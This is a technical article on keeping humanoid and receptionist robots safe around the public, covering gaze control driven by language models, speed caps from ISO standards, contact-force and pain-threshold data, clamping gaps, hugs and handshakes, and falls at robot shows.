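- Acknowledge adds a nod for people the software marks as familiar, which it did at random in this version.

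The robot's movements are built up in layers. The lowest is a neutral pose, followed by breathing and blinking, then reading, glancing, engaging and nodding. A higher layer can override a lower one, which resumes when the higher layer stops. The eyes always reach their target before the head does. During eye contact, the robot's eyes jump between the person's eyes and nose every 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, which hides that they cannot converge on a near object.

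Pan and his colleagues judged the result lifelike for an encounter of one or two minutes, but they did not test it on an audience. IEEE Spectrum's *Disney Research Makes Robotic Gaze Interaction Eerily Lifelike* argues that robots without a lifelike face could use the same method. In this method, a child who runs up waving scores highest on almost every term. This does little harm on a bust that turns only its head, but if the same score also drove a torso with arms, the child running up fastest would trigger the largest movement.

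### Learned movement and language models

Newer controllers replace parts of this hand-written control logic. In *Humanizing Robot Gaze Shifts* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, chooses a gaze target every 1.5 seconds. In tests on short videos of social situations, the model chose a newly arrived person in 19 of 19 clips, a new speaker in 17 of 20, and the target of pointing or a spoken reference in 17 of 20. When it had to look at what others were looking at, it succeeded in 12 of 17 clips, and the failures were often because the software had not detected the object. The model passed a clip if it chose the right target within two cycles, or about 3 seconds, in which time a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 4 m.

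A second model, trained on 805 human gaze shifts, splits each turn between the eyes and head. It picks at random among several plausible splits so that the robot does not repeat itself, but this also means visitors in a public hall cannot learn how far the head will swing for a given target.

In *Eye, Robot*, a vision-language model picks a person or object, a faster program tracks it between the model's outputs, and a learned model produces the eye and neck movements 60 times a second. On two-second test clips, the learned model's joint angles differed from the recorded human movement by about 0.8 degrees (root-mean-square error), compared with about 7.7 degrees for a hand-written rule in which the eyes lead the head. However, the learned model was trained and tested on the same person's movements, and nobody rated whether the result looked more natural. The system caps eye commands at 400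 degrees per second before they enter the learned model, but the neck commands come out of that model, so capping neck speed would need a separate check on its output.

*A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation* (Lee, Gillet and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a few commands, such as looking at the speaker or at an object, and lets it decide when to use them. The model took about 0.7 seconds to respond. A program on the robot's side then follows the person, taking 49 milliseconds per image. Two human annotators judged what the robot should do at each turn of six household conversations, and the version using OpenAI's model agreed with them in 72 percent of decisions. It caught every moment when it should have looked at the person, but only 19 percent of those when it should have looked at an object. This is unsurprising, since looking at the person was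 the default. For a robot receptionist, failing to look at an object is a better error than failing to look at the person.

None of the three systems lets the slow model control the motors directly. Moraes and colleagues went further with their robot head: a language model described the scene but had no influence on the robot's behaviour. Its descriptions differed from the head-direction estimates in 251 of 464 comparisons. Nobody labelled the images by hand, so it is unclear which was wrong, but the disagreement is a good reason not to let either one start a large movement.

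### The passer-by again

When the passer-by is 1 m away, the robot has to turn at 1.4 radians per second to keep up. If only the head turns, a point on its surface 0.12 m from the axis moves at 0.12 × 1.4 ≈ 0.17 m/s. If the torso turns too, with a hand held out 0.6 m from the axis, the hand moves at 0.84 m/s. In a quarter turn, the hand sweeps an arc almost a metre long and could hit a child standing beside the robot.

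When a person walks past a robot at the same speed but half the distance, their direction from the robot changes twice as fast. A robot that tries to keep facing them therefore turns fastest when people are closest, which is the opposite of what safety requires. The controller must allow the robot to fall behind. It can track the person with the eyes, let the head follow up to its speed cap, and keep the torso still until the person has stopped.

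### A speed cap that falls with distance

How fast may a part move when someone is near? Industrial robots offer a method. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this formula for robot arms under ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

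In the formula, d is the current distance, v_h the speed at which the person approaches, T the robot's reaction time, a its braking deceleration and C the margin that must remain when it stops. The result is the highest speed that leaves this margin if the person keeps approaching while the robot reacts and brakes. Parma's team used v_h = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and C = 0.25 m. These values cap the robot's speed at 1.4 m/s at a distance of 2 m, 0.56 m/s at 1 m, and zero at 0.49 m.

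The table applies these values to the passer-by, assuming that the hand or head points towards them and that the nearest part of their body is 1 m from the robot's axis.

| What follows the passer-by | Distance from the axis | Speed | Gap to the person | Cap at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.12 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.44 m/s |
| Torso, arms tucked in | 0.25 m | 0.35 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s |
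| Torso, one hand held out | 0.60 m | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m | 0 |

Only the head stays under the cap. The formula counts just the part of the robot's speed directed at the person, which is small for a hand swinging alongside a walker. But in a crowd the hand may be moving straight towards someone else, so it is prudent to apply the cap to the full speed.

Slowing the torso to 0.3 radians per second (17 degrees per second) reduces the speed of the tucked arms to 0.08 m/s, but a hand held out would still move at 0.18 m/s where the cap is zero. The robot should therefore tuck its arms in before the torso starts to turn, and should not turn at all if it cannot tuck them.

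The parameters need as much care as the formula. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites another standard, ISO 13855, which uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person but 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. Using 2.0 m/s lowers the cap at 1 m from 0.56 to 0.43 m/s. The same paper warns that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and has no certified value. The operator of such a robot can only use the longest measured stopping time, and has to add the robot's walking speed to the approach speed.

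The cap can slow a robot's work. In a 15,000-second simulation, an arm that followed only this simple rule finished 41 rounds of a factory task, while one that could also swerve around the person finished 994. A receptionist robot at a museum desk loses almost nothing by turning slowly, and visitors would find a swerving arm hard to interpret.

A speed cap of zero at 0.49 m would also stop the head whenever a child came that close. The eyes can still move because they stay inside the face. A robot meant to shake hands cannot use this rule for its arm and has to limit contact force instead.

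### Keeping the cap out of the behaviour software

The software that picks targets and generates gestures changes often, and nobody can test every sentence a language model might respond to. A small separate program should therefore enforce the cap by reducing any final motor commands that exceed it. Engineers can test this program thoroughly and leave it unchanged when they update the conversation software.

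Researchers already build humanoid software this way. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a layer that changes the commanded joint speeds as little as possible while respecting joint limits and avoiding collisions. In *Can I join you?* (2026), on a humanoid joining a group of people, a similar filter sits directly after the movement planner and has its own speed limit. The paper calls it "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee" of collision-free behaviour. Any such filter depends on accurate distance readings, which should come from protective sensors, not from the face tracker. If the readings stop arriving, the layer has to assume that someone is within reach and brake. Parma's controller similarly brakes as hard as the motors allow when it can find no safe command.

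### Early and gentle movement

People can avoid a movement they see coming. If a torso jumps straight to 1.4 radians per second, an outstretched hand travels 42 cm in the first half-second, before most bystanders have reacted, compared with less than 4 cm if the torso accelerates at 0.5 radians per second squared. Turning the eyes and head a second before the torso gives an earlier warning, because anyone watching the face can tell which way the body will turn.

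The warning works best if the head moves simply. In *Communicative Efficiency of Single vs. Multi-Axis Robot Neck Motion*, Sirithunge, Jeong and colleagues (2026) filmed an artificial neck making nods, shakes, tilts and combinations of them, and asked people what the movements conveyed. Movements around several axes at once were less clear. The gestures were small, at 5 and 10 degrees, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about turning to face someone, but it supports keeping the head level during the turn and leaving any tilt until afterwards.

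### Lost faces, two faces and the off switch

When the tracker loses a face, the head should keep moving briefly towards the predicted position, then slow to a stop and stay there. After a few seconds it can return slowly to the middle. The robot should not turn its torso to search the room. The robot in Lee's experiments turned towards the sound of the voice instead, which suits a living room. In a crowded foyer the loudest voice may belong to anyone, so only the eyes and head should follow it. Moraes and colleagues made their robot wait until a loss of attention had lasted for a set time before it changed state, which filters out single bad images.

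When two faces have similar scores, the head may swing back and forth between them. A minimum time per person, as in the Disney bust, helps prevent this. So does requiring a new face to score clearly higher, say by a fifth, for half a second before the head moves. Until then, the eyes can glance at the second person. The controller must never average the two directions, because the robot would then look at the gap between the two people. It also needs a rule for looking away. For example, the robot in *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) avoids staring at anyone for more than 5 seconds.

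If someone presses the stop button in mid-turn, the robot's hand travels another 27 cm at 0.84 m/s but only about 3 cm at 0.18 m/s. These distances assume the reaction time and braking from the formula above. Cutting the power at once may lengthen them, because a heavy torso without brakes can keep turning and an arm may drop. It is usually better to brake with the motors first and cut the power once the robot is still, with a timer that cuts it anyway if braking fails. A two-legged robot needs a different procedure because it may fall.

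When the robot restarts, its software may still be set to turn towards a visitor who has left, and many cheap servo motors jump at full speed to the first position they receive. The controller should discard the old target, read the actual joint angles, and check that nobody is within reach before moving slowly from the robot's current pose.

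## When the robot and a person touch

A slow torso and a working speed cap make contact rarer, but visitors still lean on robots, hug them and put their fingers into the joints. The harm depends largely on whether the person's body part can move away.

### Clamping and free blows

ISO, the international standards body, defines two kinds of contact in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In quasi-static contact, a moving part of the robot can trap a body part against something else. For example, a finger caught in the robot's closing elbow cannot get away, so the force rises until the motor reaches its limit. In transient contact, the body part can recoil. If the robot's forearm hits someone's arm in open space, it pushes the arm aside and the contact lasts only hundredths of a second.

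| Place on the robot | What happens | Kind of contact | Body part most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | The head nods or turns and closes a gap | Clamping | Fingers |
| Waist | The torso turns against a fixed base | Clamping | Fingers, scarves and sleeves |
| Inside of the elbow | The forearm folds up | Clamping | Fingers, a child's hand |
| Between elbow and torso | The arm tucks in | Clamping | Hand and forearm, a child's head |
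| Outstretched forearm | The torso turns | Free blow, or clamping against a wall or counter | An adult's arm or ribs, a child's face |
| Head | It turns towards someone leaning in for a photograph or a hug | Free blow, or clamping if the person cannot pull back | Face |
| Hands and arms | A handshake or hug | Clamping | Hand, chest |

Some of these contacts result from otherwise sensible behaviour. A robot that looks at the closest face will turn its head towards a visitor who leans in for a photograph. A smooth, round head slides along the visitor's cheek, but a protruding nose, ear or camera strikes it. Similarly, tucking in the arms before a turn makes the turn safer but closes the gap between elbow and torso.

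### The contact model

ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive this model step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They report that ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations, adopted the methods of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

A robot part with effective mass m_robot moves at speed v into a body part with effective mass m_person, which is at rest. The tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. It compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Momentum is conserved, so the common speed is v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_person). By then the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is the combined mass:

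m = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

The spring has stored this energy as F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(m × k)

It makes no difference whether the two bodies then bounce apart, because the force has already peaked.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the ISO/TS 15066 values for each body region. For the face, it gives an effective mass of 4.4 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 65 N, roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg object.

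When the robot turns to follow a passer-by 1 m away, the surface of its head moves at 0.168 m/s. If the head has an effective mass of 2 kg, the reduced mass of the head and a visitor's face is 1.375 kg and the peak force is about 54 N. A forearm held out 0.6 m from the axis of rotation, moving at 0.84 m/s with an effective mass of 4 kg, hits a face with about 333 N, five times the 65 N limit. To stay within the limit, the forearm would have to slow to about 0.16 m/s, a torso turn of about 16 degrees per second.

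Contact forces are higher if the person cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues point out that a trapped body part behaves as if it had infinite mass, so the combined mass equals the robot's effective mass. The head's force rises from 54 N to 65 N, exactly the limit, and the forearm's rises from 333 N to 460 N. The torso would have to slow to about 11 degrees per second. Trapping a finger, whose effective mass is only 0.6 kg, multiplies the force of the same forearm by 2.8. ISO/TS 15066 sets lower force limits for clamping but does not change the masses, so Zanella and colleagues conclude that it may underestimate the risk.

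If a robot's torso and arm turn as one rigid piece, the peak force on a trapped body part of a given stiffness is the same all along the arm. The arm moves more slowly near the shoulder than near the hand, but its effective mass is greater there by the same factor that the square of its speed is smaller. Only a slower turn, or less mass far from the axis, reduces the peak force.

### Why 54 newtons is not a pass

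The head is not safe merely because its 54 N is below the 65 N clamping limit. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains the same table of limits. For most of the body, the table allows twice the clamping force in a free blow, but it allows no increase for the face or skull. The guide tells designers to exclude contact with a person's head, even in foreseeable misuse. Where they cannot fully do so, they must minimize the contact and measure it, and the eyes and larynx must never be touched. A robot that people lean against for photographs therefore needs either a barrier or a photo mode that keeps its head and arms still, because moving gently would not meet this requirement.

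The limits are also meant for workplaces. ISO 10218-2 excludes service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025), and DGUV's guide does not cover service robots either. ISO 13482 and UL 3300 do cover robots among the public, so they are a better starting point for the overall safety case. The contact model can still help a designer compare a fast torso with a slow one, but a result below the limit does not prove that the robot is safe for visitors.

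The model's constants are uncertain too. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (2021), Behrens and Zimmermann measured tissue stiffness on volunteers. They found 233 N/mm for the forehead, compared with 150 in the specification, and 16 N/mm for the chewing muscle, compared with 75 for the face as a whole. With their forehead value, the calculated force of the same turning head hitting a forehead is 95 N instead of 76 N.

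A robot's effective mass changes with its pose, so Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a common research arm in many positions. The average limit was 0.22 m/s for contact with the face and 1.5 m/s for the chest. When they used the specification's fixed estimate of the arm's mass and assumed that clamping is always possible, the limit for the face fell to 0.10 m/s. A museum robot cannot reliably tell a face from a chest, so the limit for the face has to apply wherever a face might be.

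The table limits pressure as well as force, and for clamping on the face the pressure limit is 110 N per square centimetre. If a hard badge or camera rim concentrates 54 N on a third of a square centimetre, the average pressure is 162 N per square centimetre. DGUV counts a contact as failed if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit.

Finally, v is the relative speed, so the person's own movement counts toward it. In this model, someone who walks face first into a robot's motionless forearm at 1.6 m/s would experience a force of over 600 N. An idle robot should therefore let its arms hang close to its body.

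### Pain studies

The table's pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which 100 adults reported when pressure became painful. The force limits come from 180 publications, mostly about slight injuries. Behrens and Zimmermann note that nobody had checked these force limits on people.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) covers tests on 112 volunteers and 28 places on the body. In the clamping tests, a hand-cranked rod pressed on the skin until the volunteer released it with a switch. In the impact tests, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said stop. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. Nobody was injured. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck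 muscle as too dangerous, so the researchers estimated its limits.

The table compares the existing force limits with the ones Behrens and colleagues propose, in newtons.

| Place | Existing limit, clamped | Existing limit, blow | Proposed limit, clamped | Proposed limit, blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 130 | 110 | 150 |
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 | 65 | 40 | 70 |
| Base of the neck, at the back | 150 | 300 | 50 | 70 |
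| Breastbone | 140 | 280 | 80 | 110 |
| Belly | 110 | 220 | 60 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 280 | 150 | 250 |

The two sets agree well for the hand, the part of the body a factory worker is most likely to put in a robot's way. They disagree most for the neck and trunk, where a hugging robot would press. The existing limits would not prevent pain there, but they may still prevent injury, since early findings suggest that bruising or swelling takes about three times the force that first causes pain.

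About three quarters of people would feel slight pain at the proposed limits, because each limit is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds. According to calculations from the published parameters, a 54 N blow to the chewing muscle would slightly hurt more than half of adults. To hurt only one in twenty, the blow would have to stay near 21 N, which means turning the robot's head at about 31 degrees per second instead of 80. These figures are rough because only 20 people took part in the tests on the head.

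The proposed limits are also calculated for a workforce that is 70 percent male. The 75th percentile for clamping on the breastbone is about 51 N for women and 97 N for men. A museum with equal numbers of female and male visitors should use the lower figure.

Other studies are smaller or narrower. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 body sites, and Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men at 29. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports impact tests on 37 people and found that results varied considerably between studies because the contact conditions differed. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people, they measured far lower pressure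 thresholds, less than a third of the original on the chewing muscle. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the standards committees have received the newer measurements and are to consider them in the next revision.

### Crash tests

Sami Haddadin and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center asked when a robot causes serious injury. In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (2007), they took a lightweight robot arm to a car crash-test facility. They concluded that a robot of any mass moving at not much more than 2 m/s cannot seriously endanger an unclamped head, as measured by the car industry's injury indices. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues later built a simpler rig that imitates a crash dummy's head to test other robots.

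In the contact model, the robot's mass has little effect on the force of a blow when the head is free to move. Replacing the 4 kg forearm with a whole 66 kg robot at the same speed raises the combined mass only from 2.1 to 4.1 kg, and the force by 40 percent, because the head moves away. If the head is against a wall, the same change quadruples the force.

The car industry's indices mostly measure head acceleration, as a proxy for brain injury, and do not measure pain or broken cheekbones. A very heavy robot that hits a face at 2 m/s would produce about 1,150 N in the model, almost 18 times the 65 N limit. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that collisions at typical robot speeds can fracture facial bones. A manufacturer that cites the 2 m/s result for a robot in a museum would be addressing only brain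 injury to someone who is free to recoil.

### Children and frail people

None of these pain studies tested children. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people of working age, from 16 to 67, and excluded anyone whose medical condition could cause complications. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, tested 11 men aged 23 to 58 and turned away applicants with clotting disorders. These exclusions protected the volunteers, but they also left out the people who bruise and bleed most easily. The evidence on children is of a different kind. Zanella and colleagues mention laboratory work that measured the energy needed to break infant skull specimens.

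The evidence on age is also inconsistent. Behrens and colleagues concluded from earlier studies that age had little or no effect on pain thresholds, but four years later Lucas and colleagues cited several studies in which older people felt pain at lower pressures. These findings concern pain and don't establish how much force would break an older person's rib.

Putting a child's measurements into the contact model does not fill this gap either. If a child's head has an effective mass of 3.5 kg, the calculated force from the forearm drops from 333 to 314 N because the lighter head recoils faster. The formula makes the child look slightly safer than an adult because it leaves out the child's thinner bones and weaker neck.

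When a robot of average size holds its forearm out level, the forearm is about a metre above the floor. At that height it might bump an adult's elbow or hip, but it is level with the face of a child 1.1 m tall. Until there are contact limits for children, a prudent operator will treat any contact between a powered arm and a child's head as unacceptable, and will set the barrier, the arm's pose and its range of movement to prevent it.

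### Closing the gaps

The surest way to prevent clamping is to leave no gap that can trap a body part. A gap is safe if it always stays too narrow for a finger to enter, or always stays wide enough for the body part to get out. For wide gaps, ISO 13854, the standard on minimum gaps in machinery, gives 25 mm for a finger, 100 mm for a hand, 120 mm for an arm, 300 mm for a head and 500 mm for the whole body. The worst kind of gap lets a finger in and then closes on it, such as one that narrows from 15 mm to 3 mm as the head turns. Where children are present, gaps meant to keep fingers out should never open beyond 4 or 5 mm, because children's fingers are thin.

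A 120 mm gap is wide enough to free an adult's arm but may let in part of a small child. When the robot tucks its arms in, the elbows should stop 120 mm from the torso, and the arms should close slowly and only when nobody is within reach. No gap width makes the inside of an elbow safe, because the gap always narrows to nothing at the joint. Stopping the elbow 30 degrees short of fully folded leaves a 25 mm gap 5 cm from the axis, and a flexible sleeve can cover the narrower part. Sleeves at the neck and waist also keep out scarves and hair, but sleeves wear out and trap heat from the motors.

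Keeping the robot's arms at least half a metre from any wall, counter or display case also makes it less likely that a person they hit will be clamped against that surface.

### Lighter and softer arms

Slowing a robot's arm reduces the force of a collision more than lightening it by the same proportion. Halving the forearm's effective mass from 4 to 2 kg lowers the force by only 19 percent if the person is free to recoil, or 29 percent if they are trapped. Halving the speed halves the force in both cases, though the movement takes longer. Heavy arms still have to move very slowly. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives speed limits, based on the standard formula, of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s for two common industrial arms that could hit the back of a hand.

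Much of an arm's effective mass can come from its motors. A gearbox multiplies the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio, so a rotor with an inertia of 0.00002 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox adds 0.2 kg·m² at the joint. At a hand 0.3 m away, this is equivalent to 2.2 kg of extra mass. Designers can lower the ratio, which requires a bigger motor, or place a spring between the gearbox and the arm. In a brief collision, the spring keeps most of the rotor's inertia from reaching the person. But an arm with springs in its joints wobbles and is harder to control, and a loaded spring can fling the arm when it releases.

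Software can imitate such a spring. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's controller makes an arm behave as if it were lighter, which allowed higher speeds in simulations of two arms. A real motor has little time to do this, because in the contact model the force of the forearm on a face peaks about 8 milliseconds after first contact. Unless the controller is extremely fast, the arm's physical mass will largely determine how hard the blow is.

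Padding reduces the force more, because it softens the spring between the two masses. Foam with a stiffness of 10 N/mm over tissue of 75 N/mm gives a combined stiffness of 8.8 N/mm. This lowers the force of the forearm's blow from 333 to about 114 N and raises the speed at which it reaches 65 N from 0.16 to 0.48 m/s. The 114 N blow compresses the foam by 11 mm, so the foam should be perhaps 20 mm thick, since it turns hard once it is squashed flat.

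Padding spreads the load, but DGUV warns that the force itself must still be limited, because a soft impact can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. Padding also does not reduce the steady force of a motor pushing against a trapped person. Thick foam makes the arm bulkier, and it will get dirty and torn as hundreds of people touch it each day.

There is also reason to doubt that a larger pad always permits a proportionally faster arm. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. But when Lucas and colleagues pressed square metal blocks against the arms of their 11 volunteers, pain just above the elbow began at an average of 20 N with a 7 mm block, 64 N with a 14 mm block and only 32 N with a 24 mm block. The sample was small, and they do not know why the largest block caused pain at a lower force than the 14 mm block.

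### Noticing a contact and responding to it

A blow peaks within about 8 milliseconds, so sensors can do little to soften it. They mainly help limit what comes afterwards, especially clamping.

The cheapest way to detect contact uses sensors that the robot may already have. The software calculates the torque each joint should need for the current movement, compares it with the actual torque, and treats a large difference as contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes early force-limiting robots that estimated the actual torque from motor current and stopped when they detected contact. Gear friction makes this estimate less accurate, so a torque sensor in each joint works better but costs more.

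Both methods are least sensitive close to the joint, where clamping is most likely. Suppose the elbow controller reacts to an unexpected torque of 5 N·m. That corresponds to a push of about 17 N at the robot's hand, 0.3 m from the elbow, but 167 N on a person's finger caught 3 cm from the axis, which is above the 140 N limit for hands. A torque limit that keeps contact comfortable at the robot's hand can therefore allow a painful force in the crook of the elbow, which is another reason to cover that gap.

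A skin of pressure sensors detects touch directly and can distinguish a stroke on the shoulder from a finger in the elbow joint. However, it needs wiring across moving joints, it cannot detect contact at seams it doesn't cover, and a child patting the robot can trigger it repeatedly. Some skins detect a hand before it touches the robot, which gives the robot time to slow down. None of this counts towards safety if it runs in ordinary software. Under DGUV's measuring procedure, force and speed limits count only if they are safety functions.

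Once the robot has detected a contact, it can stop, yield or retreat. Stopping suits a free blow, because the person has already moved away, but it is the wrong response if someone is trapped. A joint that locks in place keeps squeezing, and even a short overrun before it locks increases the force. In the model, every millimetre the arm travels into a trapped face adds 75 N, until the motor reaches its torque limit. DGUV requires that people always have a means to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the mechanical brakes. A visitor will not know where such a switch is, so the robot has to release a trapped visitor without being asked.

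After touching someone, an arm can relieve the pressure quickly by retreating along the path it came by, but in a crowd someone may have stepped in behind it. A good default is for the arm to move back a centimetre or two and then yield, with the motors supporting only its weight so that anyone can push it aside. The robot should stay like this until a staff member has checked it. Cutting the power is no substitute, because the arm will drop, or lock in place if it has brakes. On a walking robot, the arms can yield only if the legs keep the robot from falling.

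### Handshakes and hugs

A robot that people touch on purpose cannot treat contact as a fault. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards barely cover sustained contact, in which long or repeated loads can cause strain that collision limits do not capture. The pain studies offer only partial guidance because they tested pressure on one spot at a time, whereas a handshake squeezes the knuckles together from the sides.

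In the safest handshake, the robot holds out its hand, stops, and lets the person close the distance. Its fingers close with a weak spring or a strict torque limit, and its arm yields as the person shakes it. The visitor must be able to pull free at any moment, without waiting for the software to recognise that the handshake is over. A pull of 10 or 15 N, which a small child can manage, should be enough. If the power fails, the fingers should open.

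The height of the robot's hand matters as much as its grip. A hand held out a metre above the floor is convenient for an adult, but a child running up to the robot may hit their face on it. If the robot cannot tell how tall a visitor is, it should offer its hand only after a staff member has positioned the visitor in front of it.

A hug deliberately clamps the chest, so the limits for chest clamping apply. Given the measurements on women, 51 N would be a more sensible ceiling than 140 N, and a gentle hug needs much less. Each forearm needs an elbow torque of 4.5 N·m to press with 15 N at 0.3 m from the elbow. The arms must control force rather than hold a position, because rigid arms would press harder each time the person breathed in.

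The limit belongs in the joint controllers because the software that decides on the hug is too slow. The hugging humanoid built by Maluleke and colleagues takes about 0.3 seconds to get from camera image to command, and arms closing at 0.3 m/s would travel 9 cm in that time.

During a hug, the person's face is beside the robot's head, so the gaze controller should keep the head still and move only the eyes. Many robot arms lock when the power fails so that they don't drop what they are carrying, which would trap a visitor mid-hug. Arms intended for hugging should go limp or spring open instead, and someone who knows how to open them by hand should be standing nearby. A venue that cannot arrange this can have the robot keep its arms at its sides while visitors hug it.

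## Falls and injuries at public shows

If a robot's arms go limp when the power fails, a visitor can get out of a hug, but if its legs also go limp, the whole robot falls, possibly onto the visitor. Since November 2025 the media have reported at least six spectators hurt at robot shows in China. A kick or a swinging arm hit four of them, and the other two were hurt by robots that moved into the audience and fell.

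### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid collapse

A humanoid stays upright as long as its centre of mass stays above its feet or the floor between them. Its balance software corrects a small sway by pressing down with the toes or heels, a larger one by moving the hips and arms, and the largest by taking a step. If the centre of mass of a 66 kg robot is 10 cm behind its toes, a steady push from behind of about 50 N at a shoulder height of 1.3 m (66 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 1.3) is the most its ankles can resist, and the robot has to step forward. A child can push that hard, and a second child standing in front of the robot would block the step.

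Cutting the power to a standing humanoid can make it fall and release the potential energy it has from its height, because only its motors keep it upright. If the joints have no brakes, they fold and the robot slumps. If they lock, it may tip over stiffly, especially in mid-step.

Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop that introduces new hazards. A walking humanoid can hardly comply, since it may need to take another step or swing its arms to reach a stable pose, and either movement could hit someone. They also argue that the usual measure of reliability, dangerous failures per hour, is poorly suited to balance because a robot can fall while every part of it is working.

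### How hard a robot lands

As an approximation, treat the IEEE group's average humanoid (163 cm, 66 kg) as a uniform rod of length L and mass m that tips over its feet. Its centre of mass drops by half its height, which releases

m × g × L / 2 = 66 × 9.81 × 1.63 / 2 ≈ 530 J

A rod turning about one end has a kinetic energy of mv²/6, where v is the speed of the other end. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed at which the head reaches the floor:

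v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s

If a robot about 1.65 m tall topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.7 m/s. The head is faster because the lower part of the rod barely moves, which leaves more of the energy for the top. The speed depends on height and not on mass, so a shorter, lighter robot lands almost as fast. One that is 1.3 m tall and weighs 35 kg releases only about 220 J, but its head still lands at 6.2 m/s.

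If the robot falls toward a child who is 1.1 m tall and stands 1.2 m away, its head would hit the child's head at about 4 m/s. In the contact model from the previous section, this produces a force of roughly 2,000 N on a face, compared with the workplace limit of 65 N. Modeled as a rod starting from rest at a lean of 5 degrees, the robot reaches the child after about one second and the floor after 1.2 seconds, which leaves little time to get away.

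Treating a falling robot as a rod gives a fair estimate if the robot topples with locked joints, but probably overstates the severity of the fall if it goes limp, because a limp robot buckles at the knees and lands closer to its feet. If the robot falls while walking, its walking speed adds to the speed of the fall.

### How far away spectators should stand

Prather and Keller give an example of a safety zone around a humanoid: a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction in which it is moving. They offer it as an illustration and do not recommend it as a requirement. A show needs more space than that, for three reasons. A robot that falls with its arms stretched out covers more than its height, about 2 m if its shoulders are 1.3 m up and its arms are 0.7 m long. It may walk some way before anyone stops it. And spectators lean over barriers. A simple minimum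 is therefore

distance = reach when fallen + speed × time to stop + margin for leaning

With a margin of 0.5 m, a robot that stays on the spot needs 2.5 m of clear space. If it can walk at 1 m/s and the staff need two seconds to notice a problem and stop it, it needs 4.5 m. A robot running at 3 m/s needs 8.5 m. The two seconds are an assumption, so an operator should measure the time with the people who will hold the controls.

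The barrier should stand at that distance and no closer. If a rail 1.1 m high stands one metre from the robot's feet, a toppling robot of average height hits it at about the neck, and its head hangs over on the spectators' side. The barrier must also be strong enough to stop a robot that crashes into it. Several humanoids lost control in August 2026 during preparations for two Beijing robotics events, and some crashed into barriers, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). The reported damage was to property. The summaries in the OECD's AI incident monitor are AI-generated, so these details need support from other reports.

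Visitors have to stand inside the fall zone to shake a robot's hand or talk to it at a reception desk, so a barrier cannot keep them at a safe distance. For these jobs, an operator can hang a two-legged robot from an overhead frame that catches it if it falls, bolt its hips to a stand, or use a robot with a different body. Prather and Keller mention overhead gantries and air bags as possible safeguards.

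### Descending before the power goes off

A robot can lower itself only if its balance software and leg motors still work. It stops walking, puts both feet down, squats or kneels, and only then switches off its motors. A robot that tips over from a squat, with its head 0.8 m above the floor, releases about half as much energy as one that falls from standing, and its head lands at 4.9 m/s instead of 6.9 m/s. The stop button should therefore start this descent and cut power to the leg motors only once the robot is down.

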